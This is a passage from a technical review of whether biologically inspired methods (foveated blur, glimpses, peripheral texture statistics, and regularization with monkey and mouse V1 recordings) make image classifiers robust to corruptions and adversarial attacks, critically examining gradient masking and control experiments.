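| Five shifted and rotated copies | 68.3 | 30.8 | 2.0 |
| Retinal sampling | 67.7 | 32.5 | 2.2 |
| VOneBlock | 68.7 | 35.8 | 11.9 |
| R-Blur | 60.5 | 39.0 | 17.2 |
| Adversarial training | 61.3 | 34.2 | 43.5 |

Retinal sampling did hardly better under attack than five ordinary copies of the image, so averaging can account for nearly all of its small robustness on this harder dataset and under a stronger attack. R-Blur did much better, but adversarial training was still 26 points ahead at about the same clean accuracy. R-Blur's advantage is clearer on corruptions, where it beat every other network in the table. The corruption test excluded Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur because they resemble R-Blur's own operations, but it included other kinds of noise and blur.

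The attack was Auto-PGD, the version of projected gradient descent in AutoAttack that adapts its step size. Shah and Raj fixed the noise in advance so that it couldn't interfere with the attack, and found that using more steps or averaging gradients made almost no difference. They also certified the robustness of R-Blur on 200 images, using a method that classifies 100,000 noisy copies of each image and calculates the size of ℓ2 perturbation that the majority answer should withstand. This method needs no attack gradients, so gradient masking can't inflate the result. The certified accuracies were close to those measured under attack, although the guarantee strictly applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to R-Blur in normal use.

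Removing one component at a time showed that noise during training contributed most to R-Blur's robustness, as it did for VOneNets under attack. The uneven blur came second, followed by using five fixations instead of one, while colour loss added little. These tests used ten categories of everyday objects and adversarial perturbations with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.008 (about 2/255), at which the complete model kept around 45% accuracy.

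Shah and Raj also tried blurring the whole image uniformly, with a σ of 10.5 pixels. This improved robustness only slightly and lowered clean accuracy, which they took as evidence for foveation. But 10.5 pixels is almost the strongest blur R-Blur applies anywhere, so this network was never given a sharp region. In a separate test, raising the factor that sets R-Blur's strength (normally 0.05) above 0.01, where σ is at most about 2 pixels, made little difference. A gentle uniform blur would have been a fairer control. Other researchers have trained networks on blurred images without any fixation point.

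To estimate how much poor fixation lowers accuracy, Shah and Raj tried 49 fixation points on a grid and counted an image as correct if any of them gave the right answer. This raised clean ImageNet accuracy by about ten percentage points, to roughly the level of the ordinary ResNet. For some images only a few fixation points worked, and these weren't always at the centre or in the corners. The gain is an upper estimate, because picking the best of 49 answers requires knowing the label and would help almost any network.

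### Glimpses and selected tokens

Active vision systems choose where to look as they process an image. In *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*, Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2024) tested two such systems: GFNet, which other researchers had designed for efficient recognition, and FALcon, which all three had helped design for locating objects. GFNet first classifies a shrunken copy of the whole image, then looks at up to three small full-resolution patches and combines what it has seen. FALcon starts from many points on a grid, expands a box around anything that looks like an object and classifies the most promising box.

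The headline result for the glimpse-based networks FALcon and GFNet is a two- to threefold gain in accuracy under attack, but the attacks were black-box. The attacker computed adversarial images on a different network and fed them unchanged to the target, without knowing that it used glimpses. With images computed on DenseNet121 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, accuracy under projected gradient descent was 30.9% for an ordinary ResNet50, 43.2% for FALcon and 55.6% for GFNet. Under the most effective of the four attacks, it was 12.3%, 20.0% and 38.5%. In these tests only GFNet reached a twofold gain, and only under two of the attacks.

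As a control, Mukherjee and colleagues also gave the ordinary ResNet50 shrunken images. The next table shows percentage accuracy under projected gradient descent, with ResNet34 as the attacker's network.

| Images | ResNet50, 96 pixels | GFNet, 96 pixels | ResNet50, 128 pixels | GFNet, 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 52.4 | 75.9 | 64.4 | 76.7 |
| Attacked, then shrunk | 46.0 | 57.8 | 54.1 | 55.5 |
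| Shrunk, then attacked | 13.2 | 34.4 | 19.6 | 36.2 |

At 128 pixels, shrinking the attacked image gave the ordinary network nearly the same accuracy as GFNet. The ordinary network had trained only on full-size images, which put it at a 12-point disadvantage on clean images. When the attacker's network was itself a ResNet50, the ordinary network outperformed GFNet, 51.4% to 46.0%. Much of the protection therefore comes from shrinking, which disrupts a perturbation computed at full size. GFNet keeps an advantage when the attack comes after the shrinking, but those attacks still didn't use GFNet's own gradients.

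FALcon gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a model loses by choosing the wrong glimpse. Its accuracy was nearly four points higher when any of its candidate boxes could supply the right answer than when only the most confident one counted.

*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) introduces a vision transformer that processes image regions selectively within a single pass. The transformer represents each image patch by a list of numbers called a token. Each block first mixes every token with its surroundings at three scales, then selects which tokens to process. The rest skip the block unchanged. A training penalty keeps the share of processed tokens near a chosen budget.

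On 100 ImageNet categories, the version with a 50% budget needed about 35% less arithmetic than DeiT-S, the standard transformer it was based on. It also scored slightly higher on clean images (81.9% against 80.9%) and corrupted ones (57.8% against 56.0%). Its average accuracy under attack was 33.3%, against 26.3% for DeiT-S, which is the 27% relative gain in the paper's headline. That average covers 12 attacks of very different strength and a test with plain Gaussian noise. Under one of the strongest attacks, an iterative method with momentum and a perturbation limit of 8/255, accuracy was only 3.1%, against 0.9% for DeiT-S.

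A version that processed every token reached 84.5% accuracy on clean images and 62.9% on corrupted ones, so the gains on both come from mixing scales, and skipping tokens reduces them. With a 20% budget, accuracy fell to 75.4% on clean images and 48.2% on corrupted ones, but average accuracy under attack rose to 45.9%.

That last figure needs checking because the choice to process or skip a token is binary and has no usable derivative, so the attacks had no gradient for changing the selection. At the 20% budget, a single-step attack reduced accuracy to 32.0%, while a ten-step attack of the same size reduced it only to 41.5%. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a warning sign of gradient masking. DeiT-S showed the normal pattern, with accuracy falling to 21.9% after one step and 6.5% after ten.

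The method also only loosely resembles foveation. Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge that every location gets the same mix of scales, so the sampling does not get coarser with distance from a fixation point. The table compares how well the five studies separated the four possible causes.

| Study | Lost fine detail | Averaged views | Random or unknown fixations | Removed background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
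| Luo and colleagues | Unlikely, as shifted crops kept the object's scale | Small effect | Probably the main cause | Small effect |
| Reddy and colleagues | Not separated by the baselines | Matched by plain crops | Preset in testing | Retinal network kept the periphery |
| Shah and Raj | Only a heavy uniform blur tested | Helps, but less than noise or blur | Fixed during attacks | Blurred, not removed |
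| Mukherjee and colleagues | Shrinking explains much of GFNet's gain | Not separated | Attacker unaware of the glimpses | Not separated |
| Akkaya and colleagues | No blur with distance | Single pass | No randomness in testing | Not separated from other skipped tokens |

### What averaging and randomness can hide

A related defence shows how much robustness can disappear under a better attack. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combines many versions of an image at different resolutions, an idea partly inspired by biology. It makes them by shrinking the image to several sizes, enlarging each copy again, and adding noise before and after the enlargement. The network processes all the copies together, and classifiers attached to several of its layers each score the categories. A rule called CrossMax then combines the scores by adjusting them so that no single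 layer or category can dominate, then taking the third-highest score for each category. This stops one fooled layer from deciding the answer.

The defence seemed to work without adversarial training. Encouragingly, unrestricted attacks on it produced recognisable features of the target category, as they often do for truly robust networks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained it with the published code and attacked it at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The table shows accuracy in per cent on 100 test images. From the fourth row on, each attack adds to the one before.

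| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Computed on a version with plain averaging, then transferred | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Among the steps after AutoAttack, replacing CrossMax with a plain average while computing the attack caused the biggest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. CrossMax had masked the gradient, and the adversarial images found without it also fooled the complete defence. Randomness was the other obstacle to the attack. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image, the surface was full of spikes, most of which vanished once they fixed the random draws.

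The first version of the re-evaluation had its own bug, which allowed perturbations up to ten times larger than the stated limit. Stanislav Fort found it, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial images and checking the size of the perturbations with a separate program.

The general point is that an attacker can average too, as Dapello and colleagues did over the VOneBlock's noise. For any random views T of an image, whether crops, fixations or noisy copies, the attack should follow the average gradient:

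$$\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\nabla_{\delta}\,L\big(f(T(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\big]$$

Averaging over views may still provide some real protection, because one perturbation has to work in most of them. But researchers can't measure that protection by attacking a single random view or by using an attacker who doesn't know about the views.

The results for retinal sampling and R-Blur are more credible than those for Luo and colleagues' crops or for GFNet and FALcon, because the attacks on the first two took the fixations into account. However, Shah and Raj computed R-Blur's fixation points on clean images and kept them fixed, so they did not test whether an attack could steer the gaze model towards a part of the image where the network fails.

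## What happens when peripheral vision is modelled as texture statistics?

Foveated blur, as in R-Blur, removes fine detail from the periphery but leaves everything else in place. So does uneven sampling, which *FOVI* (Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle, 2026) applied to a large pretrained transformer. But people lose more than fine detail in the periphery. A letter that is easy to read by itself in the periphery becomes unreadable when other letters are close to it. Blur doesn't explain this effect, called crowding, because the letter is just as large and sharp as before.

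As a rule of thumb, neighbours interfere with a letter when they are closer to it than about half its distance from the fixation point. A letter 10 degrees from fixation therefore needs about 5 degrees of clear space around it.

### What a pooling region keeps

The best-known explanation comes from Ruth Rosenholtz's group and from Freeman and Simoncelli (2011). In these summary-statistic models, the visual system covers the periphery with overlapping pooling regions that grow with distance from the fixation point. It keeps a set of texture statistics for each region but loses the exact positions of the details inside. *SideEye* (Fridman, Reimer and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this account with a simple blur that grows with distance.

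Many of the statistics are correlations between filter outputs. A simplified one for a region R is

$$C_{ij}(R)=\sum_x w_R(x)\,a_i(x)\,a_j(x)$$

Here a_i(x) is the response of filter i at position x, and the weights w_R(x) add up to 1 and fade towards the edge of the region. C is large when filters i and j tend to respond at the same places. But the sum runs over all positions, so it doesn't record which places those were.

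Suppose a region has four equally weighted positions, with a corner at the first and a plain vertical edge at the third. A vertical-edge filter responds 1, 0, 1, 0, a horizontal-edge filter responds 1, 0, 0, 0, and C is 1/4. If the corner moves to the fourth position, the responses become 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 1, but C is still 1/4. C therefore shows that the region contains a corner, but not where it is.

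A full model keeps many texture statistics, including correlations between nearby positions. Few other shapes match all the statistics of a lone letter, so it usually stays recognizable. When several letters share a region, their strokes get mixed together, and many different jumbles of strokes match these statistics equally well.

### Making a metamer

Metamers are physically different images that an observer can't tell apart. If a model keeps everything that peripheral vision keeps, two images with the same statistics should be metamers for a person looking at the right point. Researchers make such images as follows:

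1. Choose a fixation point and cover the image with pooling regions whose width is proportional to their distance from it.
2. Run the original image through filters tuned to several orientations and sizes.
3. Calculate the statistics of the filter outputs in each region.
4. Create an image of random noise and calculate its statistics in the same regions.
5. Adjust the noise image's pixels repeatedly until its statistics match the original's.

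The resulting image looks normal near the fixation point and increasingly jumbled further out. *COCO-Periph* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Texture Tiling Model, the Rosenholtz group's version of this approach, takes about six hours to produce one image on a single processor core. Fridman and colleagues cut the time to milliseconds by training a generative network to imitate the model's output.

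How large the regions can be depends on which images observers compare. *Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems* (Deza and Konkle, 2020) lists the widest regions, as a fraction of their distance from fixation, at which observers in several experiments saw no difference. Freeman and Simoncelli's observers compared synthesised images with one another, and the limit was 0.46. In later experiments, observers compared a synthesised image with the original, and the limit was about 0.2 to 0.35, depending on the model and the kind of image. Comparison with the original is the stricter test because two jumbled images can look alike even when both look wrong. The lower limits in this test suggest that people keep more information about position than the early estimates implied.

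### Scenes with a jumbled periphery

Deza and Konkle tested what a network learns from images transformed this way. They trained AlexNets and ResNet18s to sort photographs into 20 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, highways and waterfalls. They had about 100,000 images to transform, so they needed a method that took about a second per image. Their method converts the image into the features of a trained network, shifts each pooling region's features towards noise with the same texture, and converts the result back into pixels. They made the regions 0.4 times as wide as their distance from fixation to produce a stronger distortion than people experience.

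They compared four kinds of input:

- foveated texture, as just described
- foveated blur, which increases in rings around the centre
- uniform blur, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 pixels
- a reference, which goes through the same conversion without any added texture.

They tuned both kinds of blur so that the blurred images and the texture images all scored about 0.58 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity to the original that equals 1 for identical images. They trained ten networks for each combination of input type and architecture, and tested each network on images transformed in the same way as its training images.

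The texture networks classified scenes about as accurately as the reference networks and more accurately than either group of blur networks. They may have outperformed the blur networks because their images kept more useful detail. The inputs match only by SSIM, and they differ on other measures. On one that compares images through the features of a trained CNN, where higher means more distorted, the texture images scored 0.35, against 0.52 for uniform blur and 0.54 for foveated blur. Their mean squared pixel error was about twice that of either blur, but a CNN probably relies more on the features than the pixels.

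The spatial-frequency tests support this reading. Deza and Konkle filtered the test images to leave only coarse or only fine detail. The texture networks remained sensitive to fine detail, much like the reference networks, while the blur networks did not. Blur removes fine detail, whereas the texture transform keeps it but shifts it slightly. Texture networks recognised undistorted scenes well but failed on blurred ones. The foveated-blur networks performed best overall on the other groups' images.

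To test robustness to occlusion, Deza and Konkle gradually covered the images from one side, the top, the centre outwards or the edges inwards. The texture networks were more robust than the blur networks, but only about as robust as the reference networks, whose input preserved position. A jumbled periphery therefore does less harm than a blurred one, but the experiment gives no evidence that discarding position makes a network more robust to occlusion.

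An earlier draft of the paper did find that foveated networks beat networks without foveation when the centre of the image was missing. The advantage disappeared if Deza and Konkle removed the centre after the transform instead of before it, so they concluded that the transform had filled the hole with useful texture from its surroundings. This helps if the missing part resembles what is around it, as it often does in a forest, but it would help less with a face hidden behind a hand.

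In another test, each image had one scene in the centre and a different one around it. Both kinds of foveated network gave more weight to the centre than the networks with uniform input did. That could be a disadvantage when the important object is off to one side and the network can't move its gaze.

Deza and Konkle did not test scrambled images, which would have shown more directly how much the networks still relied on position. Their use of scenes also favours this kind of model, because texture alone is enough to identify an ocean or a forest path.

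### Texture and adversarial robustness

Results for scenes and objects also differ under adversarial attack. In 2021 Gant, Banburski and Deza added a foveated texture module to VGG-11, a small CNN, and attacked the network with projected gradient descent. The module significantly improved robustness on 20 categories of scene but not on 20 categories of object. The object result matters more here, since most claims about biological robustness concern object recognition. The texture transform also involves random noise, so the scene result still needs to be confirmed with an attack that averages over many draws of the noise and with one that doesn't depend on gradients.

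In 2022 Harrington and Deza synthesised images to match the internal features of an adversarially trained network, those of an ordinary network, or the statistics of a texture model. People then tried to tell the synthesised images apart from the originals or from one another, at increasing distances from the centre of gaze. Their performance fell to near chance in the far periphery for images from the adversarially trained network and the texture model, but hardly changed for images from the ordinary network.

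The adversarially trained network therefore ignores some of the same differences that people miss in the periphery. Harrington and Deza suggest that texture-like representations may help make people robust to adversarial perturbations. But their networks became robust through adversarial training, and the resemblance to peripheral vision appeared alongside it, so this result doesn't show that texture statistics cause robustness. Showing that requires adding texture statistics to an ordinary network and attacking it. Gant and colleagues did this and found no clear benefit for objects.

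### Do networks suffer from crowding?

A summary-statistic model should do worst in clutter, because crowding is the failure it was built to explain. Ordinary networks have a similar problem. In 2017 Volokitin, Roig and Poggio trained CNNs on isolated objects, mainly handwritten digits, and then tested them on objects surrounded by others. Accuracy fell as the neighbours got closer or more numerous. Networks trained with neighbours present did not generalize to arrangements they hadn't seen.

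Volokitin and colleagues also tested a network that sampled the image at several scales, with finer detail near the centre. It could recognise an object among neighbours if the object was near the centre of the image, while ordinary CNNs could not. Crowding got worse with more pooling (merging the responses of adjacent positions) in the early layers. This suggests that sharp, separate processing at the fovea helps with clutter and that pooling causes crowding.

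But crowding in networks may differ from crowding in people. In 2020 Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi ran human-style crowding experiments on three CNNs and found that several hallmarks of the human effect were weak, missing or reversed.

### Detecting objects in peripheral images

COCO-Periph moved these comparisons to photographs of everyday scenes. Harrington and colleagues applied the Texture Tiling Model to COCO, a standard dataset for object detection, the task of drawing a box around each object and labelling it. They gave all the pooling regions in an image the same size, as if the entire image were 5, 10, 15 or 20 degrees from the centre of gaze. This let them compare detectors and people at one distance at a time.

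The next table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurate its boxes and labels are.

| Detector | Original images | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.7 | 29.4 | 19.9 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, fine-tuned on COCO-Periph | 36.1 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 13.9 | 10.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, fully trained on COCO and COCO-Periph | 33.8 | 30.5 | 28.1 | 15.8 | 12.7 |
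| DINO-FocalNet-Large | 58.4 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 20.2 | 15.0 |

These scores exaggerate the failure because the transform can move an object out of its original box. Harrington and colleagues therefore gave people and detectors a simpler task. Ten people looked at a point 5 to 20 degrees from a target object while two versions of a photograph, one with the object digitally removed, appeared for 400 milliseconds each. They had to say which version contained the object. The detectors chose between transformed versions of the same photographs, and any object they found in roughly the right place counted.

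The main measure was the distance at which accuracy fell to 75%, halfway between perfect and chance. This distance was more than 5 degrees greater for people than for the detectors. Full training with COCO-Periph increased it by nearly 5 degrees for Faster R-CNN, though the model's accuracy still dropped more sharply than people's.

The transform doesn't explain the remaining gap between the detectors and people. In a control experiment, five people looked straight at the transformed images and did about as well as people who saw the originals in their peripheral vision. The transformed images therefore still contained enough information to find the object, which people could use but the networks couldn't.

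People also did worse when the photograph contained more objects, as crowding research would predict, and better when the target was large. The detectors showed neither pattern clearly, even after training on COCO-Periph. So the transform reproduces the loss of information in human peripheral vision, but a network given its output doesn't necessarily fail on the same images as people. The comparison used only 24 hand-picked photographs, and the number of labelled objects is a crude measure of clutter because the objects may be far from the target.

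Training mostly improved the detector's ability to find something in the right area. When Harrington and colleagues gave it the target's location and tested only whether it could detect the target's presence, it did worse than the original Faster R-CNN. They point out that one job of peripheral vision is to guide the next eye movement, which depends more on knowing where to look than on knowing what is there. For a detector that makes no eye movements, the better localization isn't worth the loss in detecting whether a target is present. Full training with COCO-Periph also lowered average precision by 2.9 points on ordinary COCO photographs, many of them cluttered.

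The training also brought little general robustness. Averaged over 15 corruptions, average precision was 17.3 for the original detector, 17.5 after fine-tuning and 16.7 after full training. The paper's text attributes the small gain to the fully trained detector, but its table shows the gain only for the fine-tuned one. The largest improvement was on elastic distortion, from 11.9 to 14.5 with fine-tuning and 15.0 with full training. Results on noise and contrast changes got slightly worse. Elastic distortion shifts parts of an image much as the texture transform does, so the detectors seem to have learned to tolerate the kind of change they saw in training.

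## Can recordings from early visual cortex regularize a network?

Neural-data regularization uses recorded brain activity to guide training, whereas the methods described so far change a network's layers or its input. The recordings influence training through an extra loss term called a regularizer. The finished network can be an ordinary CNN, with no added noise or unusual operations that would interfere with an attack.

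Most early experiments used recordings from V1 in one of two ways. Similarity matching trains the network to represent two images similarly when the neurons respond to them similarly. Co-training has the network predict the neurons' responses while it learns to classify. With either method, some of the benefit could come from adding any extra constraint, so interpreting the results depends heavily on control experiments that replace the recordings with something else.

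### Similarity matching with three images

Units in a network don't correspond one-to-one to neurons, which makes it hard to compare their activity directly. Similarity matching compares pairs of images instead. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, defined the similarity of images i and j as

$$S_{ij}=e_i\cdot e_j,\qquad e_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\lVert r_i-\bar r\rVert}$$

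Here r_i lists every neuron's response to image i, and r̄ is the average response over all images. S is 1 when two images shift the neurons' activity away from the average in the same direction, 0 when the shifts are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

Suppose two neurons fire 7 and 6 spikes for image A, 6 and 7 for image B, and 2 and 2 for image C. Their average responses are 5 and 5, and subtracting these leaves (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−3, −3). The similarities are

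$$S_{AB}=\frac{2\cdot1+1\cdot2}{\sqrt5\,\sqrt5}=0.8,\qquad S_{AC}=\frac{2\cdot(-3)+1\cdot(-3)}{\sqrt5\,\sqrt{18}}\approx-0.95$$

and B and C also come out at −0.95, so the full matrix is

$$S^{\text{neural}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.80&-0.95\\0.80&1&-0.95\\-0.95&-0.95&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Now suppose two units in the network respond to the same images with (5, 2), (2, 5) and (2, 2). The same calculation gives −0.80 for A and B and −0.32 for the other two pairs. The network treats A and B as near opposites, while the neurons treat them as alike. The training loss penalises the mismatch:

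$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha L_{\text{sim}},\qquad L_{\text{sim}}=\big[\operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{CNN}}_{ij})-\operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{neural}}_{ij})\big]^2$$

L_task is the usual classification loss, and α sets the strength of the regularizer. The arctanh function stretches the scale near −1 and 1, so a difference between 0.90 and 0.99 counts for more in the loss than one between 0.10 and 0.19. In the example, the pair A and B contributes 4.83 to the loss and each of the other pairs contributes 2.22, so the regularizer acts most strongly on the network's responses to A and B.

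Each training step uses a batch of labelled photographs for the first term and, for the second, a batch of image pairs that the animals saw. The animals' images need no labels and can come from a different dataset. Li and colleagues computed the network's similarity as a weighted average over five layers and learned the weights during training. Nearly all the weight usually ended up on one early layer.

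### Mouse V1 as the target

Li and colleagues recorded from mice because genetic tools let researchers measure about 8,000 units at once. The animals were awake and could run on a treadmill while they viewed grey-scale ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 × 36 pixels. They saw 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times each.

Neural responses to a single presentation of an image are very noisy. On the 100 repeated photographs, similarities from single presentations correlated at only 0.39 with the average over repetitions. Li and colleagues therefore trained a three-layer CNN to predict each neuron's response from the image, the mouse's pupil and its running speed. Similarities computed from these predictions correlated at 0.73 with the repeated measurements. The regularizer used the predicted similarities, averaged over eight recording sessions, and gave more weight to reliable and well-predicted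 neurons. The recordings therefore affected its target only through the small CNN's model of mouse V1.

Li and colleagues then trained a ResNet18 on grey-scale CIFAR-10. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, it classified about 50% of images correctly with the neural target and about 20% without a regularizer. The neural target slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. A shuffled version of the neural matrix and similarities from an early layer of VGG19, a CNN trained on ImageNet, both helped less. Similarities computed from the raw recordings did not give the same improvement, which Li and colleagues attributed to the noise in single responses.

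The adversarial tests were unusually careful for this literature. Brendel and Bethge, who had broken Nayebi and Ganguli's saturated networks, were co-authors. For each of 1,000 images, the tests searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer. The ℓ∞ tests used projected gradient descent with many step sizes and up to 200 iterations. The ℓ2 tests used a boundary attack, which starts from an image that the network classifies differently and moves along the border between the two classes towards the original. The table gives the median perturbation size, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so larger values mean more robustness.

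| Target of the regularizer | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| VGG19 features | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1, predicted | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The neural target did best under both norms, but the shuffled one already achieved about half of the gain. The gain is also small. The median ℓ∞ perturbation needed to fool the network grew from about 0.6 to 0.9 of a step on the 0–255 scale, while an adversarially trained network required more than seven steps (0.029 on a 0–1 scale). Li and colleagues fairly point out that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and protects less well under norms it wasn't trained on, but the difference here is still more than eightfold.

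### Classifying images and predicting neurons

Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, used co-training instead. Their VGG19 had a shared trunk of early layers with two branches. One branch was the rest of the classifier, and the other was a shallow readout that predicted each neuron's spike count from the last shared layer. The loss was

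$$L=\frac{1}{\sigma_c^2}L_{\text{class}}+\frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2}L_{\text{neural}}+\log\sigma_c+\log\sigma_n$$

L_class is the classification loss and L_neural is the mean squared error of the predicted responses. Training also learns σ_c and σ_n, which balance the two tasks. A larger σ_n reduces the weight of the neural errors but increases the log σ_n term, so training can't eliminate the neural task just by raising σ_n.

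Li and colleagues had considered this approach and judged it the looser constraint. A readout can compensate if the network stretches or mixes its features, so two networks could predict the neurons equally well but differ in which images they represent as similar. But co-training doesn't need a similarity for every pair of images and extends easily to other brain areas.

The recordings came from 458 V1 neurons in two awake macaques, which saw about 24,000 photographs. Safarani and colleagues first trained a model to predict the neurons' responses, then used it to generate responses to greyscale versions of all 100,000 Tiny ImageNet training images, so that both tasks could use the same images.

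They tested the network on 14 of the 15 standard corruptions, leaving out glass blur because it was slow to compute. Accuracy improved on nine, all in the noise, blur and digital groups. There was no gain on the weather group, much as with VOneNets. For each corruption, they divided the network's accuracy by that of an ordinary VGG19. These ratios averaged 118%. Corruptions on which the ordinary network does very badly have a lot of influence on this average, since a rise from 5% to 10% counts as 200%.

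Accuracy on clean images fell from 49.3% to 46.3%. Co-training on shuffled responses lowered it further, to 44.7%, and gave a robustness score of 98%, so the match between images and responses mattered here. In relative terms, though, the network trained on shuffled responses lost about 9% of its accuracy on clean images and only 2% on corrupted ones, which suggests that the meaningless task also helped slightly.

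Training directly on the recorded responses gave 109%, compared with 118% for the predicted responses. Noise in the recordings may explain the difference, but the network trained on them also had far fewer images for the neural task, and those images came from outside Tiny ImageNet.

### How close it came to an "oracle"

Co-training shapes only the shared layers, so even a perfect teacher could make the network only partly robust. To estimate this limit, Safarani and colleagues built a network they called the Oracle in three steps:

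1. Train a VGG19 on an equal mixture of clean images and images with the 14 test corruptions, with an extra penalty when the shared layer responds differently to different corruptions of one image.
2. Freeze the layers up to and including the shared one.
3. Reset the later layers and train them again on clean images only.

They then used the Oracle as a teacher in place of the monkeys. A new network learned to classify images while also predicting the responses that the Oracle's shared layer gave for V1 neurons. Both tasks used only clean images, yet the network came close to the Oracle's robustness on most corruptions. This is good evidence that co-training can transfer robustness from a robust teacher.

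The monkey-trained network was "often very close" to the Oracle, in the abstract's words, but it gained nothing on weather corruptions and lost three points on clean images, where the Oracle gained three. If a designer knows which corruptions to expect, training on them is the better choice. Safarani and colleagues argue that nobody can anticipate every corruption, so neural data is appealing because its benefit doesn't depend on knowing the corruptions in advance.

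To see what the shared layer had learned, Safarani and colleagues also reconstructed 70 photographs from its activity while limiting the total contrast, which forces the reconstruction to keep whatever the layer is most sensitive to. Compared with the ordinary network and the Oracle, the monkey-trained network put more of the contrast into regions that a gaze model marked as eye-catching, often the edges of the main object. V1 may help to direct attention to such regions, but they stress that the link with robustness is only a correlation.

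Their paper has no adversarial test. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of training with a boundary attack that targeted a particular wrong category. The average ℓ∞ perturbation needed rose from 1.34/255 to 3.09/255 with mouse similarities, and from 1.93/255 to 2.64/255 with macaque co-training. These numbers can't be compared directly with the 2019 medians, because reaching a chosen category is harder than reaching any wrong one. Both networks also improved on common corruptions, most of all on noise, which led Li and colleagues to propose that the networks rely more on coarse image detail.

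### Shuffled and random recordings

In these experiments, shuffled targets were clearly worse than real ones. Two other studies, which used macaque V1 recordings mainly to improve ordinary accuracy, found almost no difference between real and shuffled targets.

Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (*Improved object recognition using neural networks*, 2019) trained CORnet-Z, a small CNN whose four stages stand for V1, V2, V4 and IT, to match the similarities between neural responses to different images. They used recordings from 392 neurons in the early visual cortex of three anaesthetised monkeys shown 270 natural photographs. Matching these similarities during the first 10 of 100 passes through CIFAR-100 modestly raised accuracy, and it also helped when some training labels were wrong. They didn't test corrupted or attacked images.

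Shuffled recordings worked about as well. Random numbers with the mean and variance of the V1 data also beat having no target, though they did less well than the real data. Random numbers with a much higher mean were less useful still. The formula for similarity suggests why. Federer and colleagues didn't subtract the average response first, so two random response lists have an expected similarity of roughly

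$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

where μ is their mean and σ their standard deviation. With the V1 values (0.495 and 0.582) this is about 0.42, and with the higher mean of 5 it is about 0.99. The V1-like target therefore tells the network to respond quite differently to different images, while the other tells it to respond almost identically to all of them. Federer and colleagues did find that V1 targets made the activity of early units more varied, though variety alone didn't explain the gain, because it kept growing at settings where accuracy fell.

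Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, used recordings from the same monkeys with a more flexible loss. One small network compresses the CNN's activity to ten numbers, another does the same to the recordings, and training maximises the correlation between the two sets. The compression can ignore unreliable neurons and parts of the CNN's activity that the recordings don't cover, which a plain similarity matrix can't do. CORnet-Z's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 47.4% to 52.3%, compared with 49.5% for Federer and colleagues' method. ResNet50, which was much more accurate to begin with, gained only half a point (68.1% to 68.6%).

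The network trained on shuffled recordings came within 0.4 points of the accuracy of the one trained on real recordings. But the network trained on real recordings was more robust under weak and moderate attacks, and Pirlot and colleagues conclude that the detailed responses contribute to robustness. Their only attack was the one-step fast gradient sign method. As Li and colleagues noted in 2023, such weak attacks give only a loose upper bound on the smallest perturbation that fools a network, so the difference in robustness still needs to be confirmed with an iterative attack.

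### Replacing the neurons with pixels

Shuffling breaks the link between each image and its target, so it can show that this link matters, but not that the link has to come from neurons. A better control computes a sensible target for every pair of images without using any recordings.

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, built such an alternative for the mouse experiment. They first compared the mouse V1 similarities with pixel similarities, which they computed by treating each photograph as a list of pixel values, subtracting the mean and applying the same formula as for neurons. The two correlated at 0.83, so photographs with similar pixel values, for instance because both are bright at the top and dark at the bottom, mostly also produced similar responses in the model of mouse V1.

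Putting the pixel similarities straight into the loss helped somewhat against Gaussian noise and a boundary attack, but not against one-step attacks computed on another network. The V1 matrix covered a wider range of values than the pixel matrix, so Attias and colleagues exaggerated the pixel values with a threshold T:

$$S^{T}_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S^{\text{pixel}}_{ij}>T\\-1 & \text{if } S^{\text{pixel}}_{ij}<-T\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

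Attias and colleagues mostly used T = 0.8. If images A, B and C had pixel similarities of 0.85 for A and B, −0.30 for A and C, and 0.10 for B and C, the targets would be 1, 0 and 0. (In practice they used values just short of 1 and −1, because arctanh is infinite at those points.) The network then learns to respond almost identically to A and B and to treat C as unrelated to either. They interpret this as treating very similar images as small perturbations of one another.

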